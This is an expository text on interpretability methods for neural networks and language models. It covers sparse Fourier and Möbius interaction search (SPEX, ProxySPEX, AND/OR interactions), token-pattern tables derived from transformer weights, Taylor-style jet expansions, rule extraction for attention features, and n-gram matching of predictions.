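When a method picks new regions for every image, its terms stop being functions of their own regions. We can avoid this problem by narrowing the goal to one fixed input, such as a single review or photograph, and describing only how the output changes when parts of it are masked. Each of the n parts is then either masked or unmasked, so the output is a function of n bits and has exact Möbius and Fourier forms. But a review of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ masked versions, and each form can have as many terms. A short sum exists only if nearly all of these terms are negligible, and it is useful only if we can find the rest without checking every term.

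### Two words and four outputs

Suppose a network scores how positive a text is, and we mask the words "not" and "good". The score is 0 with both words masked, −0.2 with only "not" kept, 1.0 with only "good" kept, and −0.8 with both kept. Measured from the fully masked text, the pair term is

$$-0.8-(-0.2)-1.0+0=-1.6$$

Without an interaction, the two words together would score 0.8, and the actual score is 1.6 lower.

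In the Fourier form, where s is +1 for a kept word and −1 for a masked one, the pair coefficient is −0.4, and the whole function is

$$f=-0.5\,s_{\text{not}}+0.1\,s_{\text{good}}-0.4\,s_{\text{not}}s_{\text{good}}$$

The two pair terms differ by a factor of 4 only because of the coding. The main effects of "good" differ because one is the word's effect in an otherwise empty text, where it adds 1.0, and the other is its average effect over texts with and without "not", which is only 0.2. The pair term accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.42, so no additive surrogate can have an R² above 0.62 on these four texts.

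The Möbius form is also more sensitive to small errors than the Fourier form. A Möbius term of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent error of 0.01, a term of order ten has an error of about 0.32. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, so the errors mostly cancel.

### Turning the search into a decoding problem

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the large terms in the Fourier form. For a classifier, it uses the logit of one class as the output. For a model that writes an answer, it measures how probable the original answer remains after masking.

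A text of 1,000 words has about 8.3 trillion sets of up to five words, far too many to test one at a time. If only a few sets have large coefficients, testing them in groups is enough. SPEX takes eight random masks and queries the network on all 256 combinations of them. Applying the Fourier formula to these 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of the coefficients in one group of sets. Every possible set belongs to exactly one group. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a two-thirds chance of being the only large one in its group. SPEX runs the procedure with three independent choices of masks, so about 97 per cent of the large coefficients should each be the only large one in their group at least once.

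A large number gives the size of a coefficient but not which set it belongs to. To find the set, SPEX repeats the 256 queries, flipping the same selection of parts in every mask, from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of parts from its set. Flipping "not" alone would turn the −0.4 in the example into 0.4, while flipping both words would leave it unchanged. Each repetition thus gives one yes-or-no answer about the set. Ten such answers can identify a single word among 1,000, one for each binary digit of its position. Sets of up to five words take about 50.

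SPEX takes its questions from a BCH code, which engineers use to repair messages damaged in transmission. A decoder for this code receives a short list of parity checks and works out which few bits of a long message are wrong. SPEX gives the decoder the sign changes as parity checks, and the "wrong bits" it returns are the members of the set. The smaller coefficients in a group can make some of the signs misleading. In the basic version, the misleading signs and the parts in the set can total at most five, so a pair leaves room for three misleading signs. When a sign is hard to read, SPEX tries several likely readings.

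Once SPEX has identified a set, it estimates its coefficient by undoing the sign changes and averaging. It then subtracts the coefficient from the groups that contain it in the other two choices of masks. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its group, and the search continues until it finds nothing new.

An input with 8 to 11 parts takes about 16,000 queries, and one with 1,000 to 2,000 parts takes about 43,000. The number of queries grows slowly because only the number of questions depends on the input's length, and it grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that length.

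### How much of the output SPEX explained

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two sets of questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed R² on 10,000 random masks of each input. In the table, the first-order column gives the better result from two additive fits, LIME and Banzhaf values. The last column gives the result for the best earlier interaction method, which has to list every term up to a chosen order.

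| Input and parts | Number of parts | SPEX | First order | Earlier interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| Questions on a paragraph, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
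| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| Questions on several articles, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

The first-order fits also show how far from additive these models are. Banzhaf values are the best additive fit when every mask is equally likely, so their R² estimates the highest R² that main effects alone can reach. For the questions, that estimate is often below one half. SHAP values did much worse, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, because they are designed to add up to the output for the complete text, not to predict outputs for random masks.

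On short inputs, earlier interaction methods did about as well as SPEX, and on the articles slightly better. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many terms to list. Its perfect score on the shortest reviews means little, because an input of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than the planned number of queries, and the "sparse" sum for these reviews kept about 37 per cent of all possible terms. As the reviews grow longer, SPEX finds fewer terms, 82 on average for the longest, and leaves more of the variance unexplained.

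The terms SPEX finds can still be informative. For one question about 128 sentences from several articles, the largest order-three term contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the people on the track, and asked GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found a strong order-four interaction between both mentions of the trolley and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the problem.

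For the Llama model, many of the harmful terms involved the last sentence, which mentions that the reader has not stretched. Deleting this sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent. This check is useful because it tests the sum's prediction on a text someone might actually write.

### Fitting trees first

Running tens of thousands of queries per input takes a lot of compute with a large model. When a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this second regularity to reach the same R² with about a tenth as many queries.

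To measure this, they take the sets with the k largest coefficients, remove one part at a time from each, and check whether the smaller set is also among the k. They then average the fraction of checks that each set passes. For the sets ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the average is 7/8, because the first three pass every check and {1,3} passes one of two ({1} is on the list but {3} is not). On 20 reviews and 20 captioned images, the average was above 80 per cent for every k they tried.

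Some of this regularity comes from the Fourier form, which turns a single AND into equally large coefficients for every subset of its inputs. A network that responds only to a whole group of words together can therefore produce a high average, so a high average doesn't show that the network built the interaction up from smaller ones. This doesn't affect the search, since the subsets still lead to the larger set.

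ProxySPEX runs the network on randomly masked copies of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs, with each small tree correcting the error left by the previous ones. Because trees grow one split at a time, an interaction is easy to find if one of its parts has an effect alone.

The Fourier coefficients of a tree can then be computed exactly, starting from the leaves. At each split, averaging the coefficients of the two branches gives the coefficients for sets without the splitting part, and half their difference gives those for the same sets with that part added. Suppose a tree splits on "not" and then on "good". With "not" masked, the scores are 0 and 1.0, which is 0.5 + 0.5s, where s is the sign for "good". With "not" kept, they are −0.2 and −0.8, which is −0.5 − 0.3s. The average is 0.1s, and half the difference is −0.5 − 0.4s. These match the coefficients found earlier,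 0.1 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −0.4 for the pair. Adding up the coefficients of all the trees gives the surrogate, and about 200 coefficients were enough to keep its R².

Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for an input with 100 parts. They tested four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 parts. ProxySPEX explained 15 to 25 per cent more than a sparse additive fit, which stopped improving with more queries because main effects alone could explain no more. SPEX competed with the additive fit only at the larger numbers of queries. ProxySPEX reduced running time about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger model of images and captions. These reductions were smaller than the reduction in queries because fitting the trees also takes time.

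The method fails when a function has large terms but no large terms on subsets of the same inputs. In one test, the function was a sum of ten Fourier terms, all of order five, and the trees fitted it poorly. No single split reduces the error on such a function, so there is no basis for choosing which part of the input to split on.

The parts can also be inside the network. Butler and colleagues treated 96 attention heads from three layers of a Llama model as the parts, and the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. They measured accuracy 5,000 times, each time with a random set of heads switched off. When they used the resulting sum to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate than when they used an additive fit, which leaves out interactions. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers.

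### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied the same problem in the Möbius form. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, describe each term I(S) as an AND relation, because it counts only if every part in S is kept. The matching property holds for every masked version of the input:

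$$v(T)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subseteq T}I(S)$$

where v(T) is the output when the parts in T are kept. In the two-word example, the terms are −0.2 for "not", 1.0 for "good" and −1.6 for the pair. If only "good" is kept, the sum is 1.0, and if both words are kept, it is −0.8.

AND terms are inefficient when several parts carry the same information. If any one of ten words is enough to raise the score by 1, an exact sum of AND terms needs 1,023 of them. The group therefore added OR interactions, which count when at least one part is kept. In this example, a single OR interaction can replace all 1,023 AND terms. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of kept and masked parts exchanged.

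Using both AND and OR terms requires deciding how much of each output each kind should explain. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, choose the split that minimises the sum of the terms' absolute values. They also let each output shift by up to 1 per cent of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs, to remove small errors that high-order terms would amplify.

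This rule doesn't always give a unique set of terms. The AND terms in the example have sizes 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. An OR term of 1.0, a term of −1.2 for "not" and an AND term of −0.6 give the same four outputs, and their sizes also add up to 2.8. Because of this gauge freedom, the AND term for "not" and "good" can be −1.6 or −0.6, and "good" can have a main effect of 1.0 or none.

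### When the group can prove sparsity

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has relatively few large AND terms under three conditions. Let ū(k) be the average increase in the output, compared with the fully masked input, when k parts are kept.

- No interaction has an order above some limit M.
- The average ū(k) never falls as k grows.
- It doesn't rise too suddenly either: for some constant p and all k′ ≤ k, ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)ᵖ ū(k).

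If p is 2, for example, masking half of the parts can remove at most three quarters of the average increase. The last condition excludes the AND of all parts, whose output stays at zero until every part is present. Parity violates the second condition because its average output alternates between 0 and 1.

The strength of the first condition depends on M. With 20 parts and M = 5, it leaves only 2 per cent of the possible terms before the other conditions are applied. The condition is much weaker in the Go paper's example, where it excludes only interactions among more than 70 stones.

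The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, "not good" has only three terms even though it violates the second condition, since its average output is 0.4 with one word kept and −0.8 with two. A long text that contains a negation may still satisfy that condition, because it concerns only averages over many masks.

Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the network's architecture. In their experiments, most terms were close to zero in many kinds of network for tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes. But the proof's conditions describe the outputs of a trained network, so one network can fail to meet them even if another trained for the same task does. The proof is useful for a particular network only after someone has checked that the network meets the conditions.

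### Experiments on language models in 2026

Zhang and colleagues used AND and OR interactions to study fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on examples of a specific task. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions, and extracted the interactions at different stages. A single input typically had 50 to 150 interactions, which took 30 to 50 seconds to extract.

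In roughly the first 1,000 training steps, fine-tuning removed many interactions and added few. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and almost none appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their total strength was shared with the second model. Later, many new high-order interactions appeared, and the gap between the training and test losses grew. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a brief removal of noise followed by overfitting.

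They suggest that large fine-tuning datasets may therefore add little, but the experiment doesn't test this. Training made 30 passes over the data with 64 examples per step, so on the 58,000 emotion comments the first 1,000 steps are about one pass. The later interactions thus emerged while the models were training on repeated examples. It's unclear whether new examples would have had the same effect.

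In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at how stable the interactions are when only the wording around a question changes, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". For a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

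Across many questions, when the change of wording altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7 per cent kept both their sign and approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent were unstable in the cases Qin and colleagues examined. They used such changes to compute a sensitivity score for each of 50 open models. Fine-tuned models and larger models scored lower, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

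Qin and colleagues treat the unstable interactions as evidence of unreliable reasoning that can't be seen in the model's answers. But some of the instability may come from the measurement. High-order terms combine many outputs and amplify small changes in them, and the division between AND and OR terms can change even if the outputs barely do. The high-order terms were the least stable, which is consistent with both explanations. Comparing the outputs for all masked versions of the input under the two wordings would help to tell the explanations apart. If those outputs hardly change, large changes in a few terms are weaker evidence of unreliable reasoning.

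### Matching alone is no evidence

The complete set of AND terms, like any sum with terms of every order, matches any function, even a list of random numbers. Adding OR terms gives about twice as many terms as outputs. This match is therefore no evidence of how a network works.

The group answers that the number of large terms is an empirical finding. Qin and colleagues, for instance, found that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduced the outputs for all masks. This result should be compared with a baseline, because a few terms will be the largest in any function. If the outputs were independent random numbers, the largest 5 per cent of the Fourier terms would explain about 28 per cent of the variance. A near-perfect match is much better than that, though the comparison is only rough for AND and OR terms, which are also chosen to be sparse.

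Even a small percentage of the terms can be a long list. The question about eggs has 13 words in its text and options, which gives about 16,000 AND and OR terms, and 3 per cent of those is nearly 500. Counting the terms above a threshold also doesn't show that a short sum is enough, because many small terms can add up to a large error. The R² that Kang and colleagues report on masks not used for the fit is better evidence.

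The sums can also cover less of the input than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues usually select fewer than ten words or phrases and leave the rest of the prompt unmasked. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) acknowledges that the match then covers only the selected parts. With ten selected words, the sum describes 1,024 versions of the prompt and can't show how the other words contribute.

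### What the network sees in place of a masked part

Masking is meant to remove information, but the network still receives something in place of the masked part. Kang and colleagues replace words with the unknown-word token and blur the masked squares of a photograph. Zhang and colleagues replace a word's internal vector with one meant to carry no information. Deleting a word instead would shift all the following words to new positions.

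The placeholder itself may affect the network's output. Suppose a different placeholder for "good" changes the score of the text that keeps only "not" from −0.2 to −0.6, while the other three scores stay the same. The pair term then changes from −1.6 to −1.2, although neither the network nor the original text has changed. The number of terms can change too. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work in which their group chose the baseline values to make the interactions sparse. This is a reasonable way to pick a baseline for a short explanation, but the sparsity then depends partly on the choice of baseline.

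No placeholder is neutral for every network. A practical check is to repeat the extraction with two or three placeholders and trust the terms that appear each time. If a placeholder appeared often in the network's training inputs, as a mask token did for many text models, the network's outputs for masked texts are less likely to be arbitrary.

### Texts with half their words missing

Most of the masked texts are unlike anything people write. SPEX and ProxySPEX keep each part with probability one half, so a masked version of a 1,000-word text almost always has between 450 and 550 of the original words. R² is averaged over these versions, and the original text is only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a surrogate can have a high R² and still predict the output for the original badly.

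Ren and colleagues argue that a well-trained network should handle incomplete inputs because real objects are often partly hidden. This is plausible for a photograph with a few covered patches, but less so for a review missing every other word. Better evidence comes from a test in which Kang and colleagues removed only the few parts that were most influential according to each surrogate. On the two sets of questions, for inputs of 32 to 63 parts, removing the parts chosen by SPEX changed the output the most. On reviews of the same length, SPEX was about as good as order-two methods.

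Another option is to keep each part with 90 per cent probability, which brings the masked texts closer to the original. As in the earlier example of AND on two bits, this changes the terms and usually gives main effects a larger share. SPEX relies on masks in which each part is equally likely to be kept or masked, but the trees in ProxySPEX could be fitted to other masks.

### One input at a time

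Even a sum that matches the network on every mask describes it on only one input. The term for "not" and "good" is a number for those two words in one particular text. It can't be used to predict what would happen if "good" were replaced by "excellent", or if the same two words stood further apart in another review. The surrogates in earlier sections could predict the output for a new table row or protein sequence, but this one can only do so for another mask of the same text.

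Ren and colleagues point to earlier findings that inputs of the same category share many of their large interactions, and Zhang and colleagues found interactions shared between models. We would expect such overlap if the terms reflected general rules in the network. But Qin and colleagues' results show that a term can change sign when only the wording around a question changes, so a single extraction is weak evidence of a rule. Finding terms that recur takes many extractions. SPEX needs about 39,000 queries for a text of 500 words, so a thousand such texts would take about 39 million.

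## Turning a language model into tables of token patterns

Unlike a sum fitted to the masked versions of one text, a table of token patterns would apply to every text. One entry might raise the logit of "Obama" after "Barack", and another might raise the logit of "mind" after "in" if "keep" appeared earlier. For very small language models, we can compute such tables directly from the weights. For larger models, researchers have computed partial tables, or matched the model's predictions to patterns counted in its training data.

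A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. The input parts are the positions in the sequence, and each position holds one of roughly 50,000 tokens. The pattern "Barack", then "Obama" has one input token, "Barack", so it is a main effect on the logit of "Obama". The pattern "keep … in", then "mind" is a pair term because it has two input tokens, "keep" and "in".

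### Multiplying out a one-layer model

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) derived the tables for a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for the token at each position. The embedding is the starting value of that position's *residual stream*, a running total to which every later part of the model adds its output.

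An *attention head* applies the attention step described earlier to the streams of the current and earlier positions, transforms the weighted average and adds the result to the current stream. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. Finally, the model multiplies the current stream by a matrix W_U to get the logits:

$$\text{logits}=W_U\Big(e(b)+\sum_h\sum_i A^h_i\,W^h_OW^h_V\,e(a_i)\Big)$$

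Here b is the current token, aᵢ is the token at position i, e(a) is the embedding of token a, and Aᵢʰ is the weight that head h gives to position i. The matrices W_V and W_O are the head's transformation. Multiplying out the bracket gives a sum with one term for each path from the input to the output:

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,e(b)+\sum_h\sum_i A^h_i\;W_UW^h_OW^h_V\,e(a_i)$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. Each of the others passes through one head. The attention weights come from a score for every pair of tokens,

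$$s^h(b,a)=e(b)^{\top}\,W_Q^{h\top}W_K^h\,e(a)$$

which the softmax exponentiates and divides by the total over all positions.

Every matrix in these formulas is fixed after training. If W_E is the matrix of all the embeddings, we can therefore compute the results for the whole vocabulary at once and store them in tables:

| Table | Matrix product | Meaning of an entry | Number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
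| Direct path | $W_UW_E$ | Effect of the current token on the logit of the next | 1 |
| Attention scores | $W_E^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_KW_E$ | How strongly the current token attends to an earlier one | 1 per head |
| Output effects | $W_UW_OW_VW_E$ | Effect of an attended token on the logit of the next | 1 per head |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, with 62.5 billion entries in total. The model has far fewer weights than entries because each table is the product of much smaller matrices. If a head works with 64 numbers per token, 6.4 million numbers determine each of its two tables.

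A head's two tables together describe patterns of the form "A … B, then C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. The attention score measures how strongly B attends to A, and the output effect measures how attending to A changes the logit of C. One of their models had learned "Israel … K", then "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Most of the patterns were simpler. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that they made the tokens they attended to more likely to appear again. Some of this copying made up for the way the model splits words. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

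The direct path resembles a table of how often one token follows another, but it should match those frequencies only in a model with no attention layers. In a model with attention heads, the direct path supplies the part of the frequencies that the heads don't.

The entries also have gauge freedom, meaning that different values can give the same model output. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, we can add 3 to the effect of every attended token on the logit of "mind" and subtract 3 from every direct-path entry for "mind" without changing the model's output. Adding a constant to all the attention scores of one current token also changes nothing, so scores from different current tokens aren't directly comparable. Anyone who searches the tables for their largest entries should therefore centre them first.

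The derivation also simplifies by ignoring the positional information that real models use, although a few heads in the one-layer models mostly attended to a fixed position, such as the previous token. It ignores layer normalisation too, a step that rescales the residual stream.

### Why "keep … in bay" gets a high score

A complete table of skip-trigrams for one head would have 50,000³ entries, or 125 trillion. The head has to represent all of them with two tables of 2.5 billion entries each, so some of the skip-trigram entries must be wrong.

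Consider the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". To produce the first, a head has to attend from "in" to "keep" and raise "mind". To produce the second, it has to attend from "at" to "keep" and raise "bay". But the output effect of "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 in both cases, and "keep" has an effect of 4 on both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to the logit in all four cases:

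| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +2 | +2 |
| "keep … at" | +2 | +2 |

Choosing different numbers doesn't help, because every entry is a weight for the row times an effect for the column, so the product of the two correct entries always equals the product of the two wrong ones. The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" appears in the text. A second head could cancel the wrong entries in these phrases, but it would face the same constraint elsewhere.

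Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the tables. The extracted tables show that "keep in bay" and "keep in mind" have a common cause, which a person who saw only the model's outputs would have no reason to suspect. They did not measure how much these errors reduce the model's accuracy.

### Where the sum stops being local

The direct path is a true main effect. The head terms would be true pair terms if the attention weight on A depended only on A and B, but the softmax makes it also depend on every other token in the context. For example, the pattern "keep … in" can add 2 to the logit of "mind" in a short text but only 1 in a longer one, where more tokens share the attention.

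This can also create interactions that no sum of skip-trigrams contains. Suppose a text consists of "very" or "not", then "good" or "bad", then a colon. The next token should be "yes" after "very good" and "not bad", and "no" after "very bad" and "not good". If all four texts are equally common, the answer is "yes" half of the time given any one of the words, so patterns with one earlier word don't help predict it. But two heads together can solve the task. The first attends to "not" if it is present, which has no effect on the logits. Otherwise it attends to the second word, where "good" raises the logit of "yes" and "bad" raises the logit of "no". The second head does the same with "very" in place of "not" and with the effects of "good" and "bad" reversed.

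Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models as a combination of token pairs and skip-trigrams. Their tables contain everything needed to compute the model's output, but combining them requires dividing by a total over all positions, so the result isn't a sum of local functions. The paper mentions this normalisation in a footnote.

One way around this is to run the model on a text, record the attention weights and hold them fixed. The logits are then an exact sum of one term per token. But the weights in this sum depend on the whole input, as in the Sum-of-Parts image classifier, so the sum explains only that text and can't be used to predict what happens when a word changes.

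Adding layers makes the problem worse. With two attention layers of 12 heads each, multiplying out gives 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. With 12 such layers, there are about 23 trillion paths. The attention scores in the second layer also depend on what the first layer wrote into the stream. This allows *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head can complete a name that never appeared in the training data, so its behaviour is easier to state as a rule than as a table of particular tokens.

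### Taylor terms for full models

Most language models also have MLP layers between the attention layers. At each position, an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything earlier layers have written to the stream, so the multiplication cannot be carried through the first MLP. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) handle the MLP layers with Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a chosen centre from its value and slopes at that point.

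Suppose the stream is the sum of two contributions, 1 and 2, and the nonlinear step squares it, so the output is 9. The simplest expansion, of order zero, replaces the output with a weighted average of the function's values at each contribution. With equal weights this gives (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and leaves a remainder of 6.5. An expansion of order one also uses the slope at each contribution to estimate the function at the full sum. Expanding around 1 gives 1 + 2·2 = 5, and expanding around 2 gives 4 + 4·1 = 8. Their average is 6.5, which reduces the remainder to 2.5. The order-one expansion is more accurate, but its terms use the full sum and so mix the contributions again, whereas each order-zero term depends on only one contribution.

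Repeating this at every block (an attention layer or an MLP) gives a sum of paths plus a remainder. With L blocks there can be 2ᴸ paths, and a user chooses which to evaluate for every token in the vocabulary. The shortest path goes from the embedding directly to the output and gives a table of token pairs. This table includes the final normalisation, which the one-layer derivation left out. Paths through one MLP give more tables of pairs, and paths through one attention head give tables of skip-trigrams. The method needs only the network's weights.

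The paths and the remainder always add up to the original network because the remainder, like the all-inputs term in the general formula, is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Chen and colleagues say that the remainder does not generally vanish at higher orders, and that their expansions rewrite a network and don't aim to approximate it in any strict sense. The remainder's size has to be measured for each model.

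In tests on 100 sentences with GPT models of several sizes, the logits of a related expansion often had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own. But that expansion's terms were the outputs of whole blocks, computed from the complete sentence, so this result doesn't show that the tables of pairs and skip-trigrams closely approximate the model. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. It ignores the overall size of the logits, and it can be high just because both sets share a large constant, which has no effect on the probabilities.

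### What the extracted tables were used for

Chen and colleagues first used the tables to find out what individual parts of a model do. In OLMo-7B, the path through one MLP favoured the ending "-ing". In Llama-2-7B, the paths through two MLPs did so. Other tables pointed to attention heads for mathematical notation, for dates and for phrases such as "for use purposes".

To check these roles, the researchers switched off each part and measured the logit of a token it was supposed to favour. The logit fell every time, but for the attention heads it fell by only 0.0001 to 0.157, which lowers the token's odds by between 0.01 and about 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that other parts of the model may do the same job, and that they had selected only some of the relevant paths. Where the drops were smallest, the pattern in the table is present in the weights but hardly affects the model's behaviour.

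The second use was to follow a model through training. The researchers extracted the strongest token pairs from versions of OLMo-7B saved during 555,000 steps of training. The early pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling", but by about step 200,000 the ten strongest were ordinary combinations. The list of the 1,000 strongest pairs kept getting closer to its final form long after the training loss had almost levelled off by step 50,000. The score of "at least" rose quickly and later fell, perhaps because the model had learned how many other words can follow "at". The score of "make sure" was still rising at the end of training.

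The tables can also show what changes when developers train a model further. After training on code, the pairs that had gained most in Llama-2-7B included programming terms such as "getters". A comparison with the chat version of the model, which developers had trained further on human feedback, gave a more surprising result:

| Measure of toxicity | Llama-2-7B | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, a standard test | 21.25 | 0.0 |
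| Probability of toxic token pairs in the table | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| Toxic output, prompts alone | 38% | 23% |
| Toxic output, very mild added context | 49% | 35% |
| Toxic output, medium added context | 64% | 64% |
| Toxic output, strong added context | 88% | 84% |

The standard test suggests that the further training removed all toxicity, while the table of token pairs shows a reduction of only 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the toxic knowledge is still in the model, and the last two rows support this. The table of pairs is weaker evidence because it leaves out every path through attention, so it would have stayed the same if the further training had made the model respond differently to the text before the current token.

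### Rules for single attention features

A different approach keeps the attention weights in the description and identifies which tokens raise or lower them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They described each head's input and output in terms of *features*, which they found with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few items from a long list. In the first layer, most input features stand for a token or a few similar tokens.

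The method computes two kinds of score from the weights for each output feature. The value score measures how much an input feature raises the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly an input feature at the current position attends to another at an earlier position. These scores give rise to three types of rule.

- A *skip-gram rule* such as "If … then" turns the output feature on. The current token, "then", attends strongly to "If", and "If" has a high value score.
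- An *absence rule* turns it off. One feature was active on "com" when "://" had appeared earlier, so it seemed to mark the ends of web addresses. But if "twitter" was also in the text, "com" attended more strongly to "twitter" than to "://", and the feature was suppressed.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often a token has appeared. Another feature in the first layer became more active when "games" occurred several times.

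The absence and counting rules result from the normalisation. The value score of "twitter" was −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly and mostly takes attention away from "://". The rule therefore involves three tokens at once, and no list of pairs can express it. Counting works similarly. Suppose each occurrence of "games" has an exponentiated score of 1, and the first token of the text has an exponentiated score of 4 and no other effect. One occurrence of "games" then gets a weight of 1/5, two together get 2/6, and four get 4/8, so a feature that turns on above 0.3 needs at least two occurrences.

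The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so finding the rules takes some shortcuts. The researchers keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most strongly. They then rank these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how much each pair affects the output feature on a few example texts. The second ranking needed fewer rules to find most of the cases where the output feature was active, but it also produced more false positives.

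The test was to predict whether a feature is on or off. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from every head and found that about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of them well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions were still worse, perhaps partly because the input features are a less suitable description in those layers.

These results probably make the rules look better than they are. The test used the texts that activated a feature most strongly and randomly chosen texts in which it was off, so it included few near misses, such as texts that match a rule but leave the feature inactive. The researchers acknowledge this and note that an on-off test also ignores how strongly a feature is active. Even a good set of rules would be long. The 144 heads have about 295,000 output features, so 100 rules per feature would total more than 29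 million, not counting the MLP layers.

The paper gives different figures for the share of features with an absence rule. The abstract puts it at more than a fourth, apparently for the first layer, the introduction at more than a third, and the results section at a majority. According to the appendix, absence rules become more common in later layers, so a lower figure for the first layer is compatible with a majority overall, but that doesn't explain the difference between a fourth and a third. The criterion is easy to meet, since a feature counts if any of the thousands of input features receives more attention than the main one and has a value score even slightly below zero.

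The frequency of such distractors in real text is more informative. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active there. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the feature became weaker with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would help to show how much of the weakening is specific to the distractor.

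The rules describe what one head adds to the residual stream. Predicting the next token would still require following these features through all the later layers.

### Matching predictions to counts in the training data

Before neural networks, many language models were tables of *n-grams*, sequences of n tokens, each with a count of how often it occurs. To predict the word after "the tired dog", such a model looks up which words followed that phrase in its data. Nguyen (*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, 2024) studied how often a transformer's predictions match such a rule, without looking at the weights.

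Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly these words, another what followed "the dog", and a third what followed "the", any word, and "dog". With seven tokens there are 378 different rules. For every position in a test text, Nguyen computed every rule's prediction and selected the one closest to the transformer's.

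One transformer had 160 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the selected rule and the transformer ranked the same token first.

| Available rules | How the rule is selected | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | Closest to the transformer | 78.0% | 65.0% |
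| Keep or drop | Closest to the transformer | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Last few tokens, all kept | Closest to the transformer | 65.6% | 52.8% |
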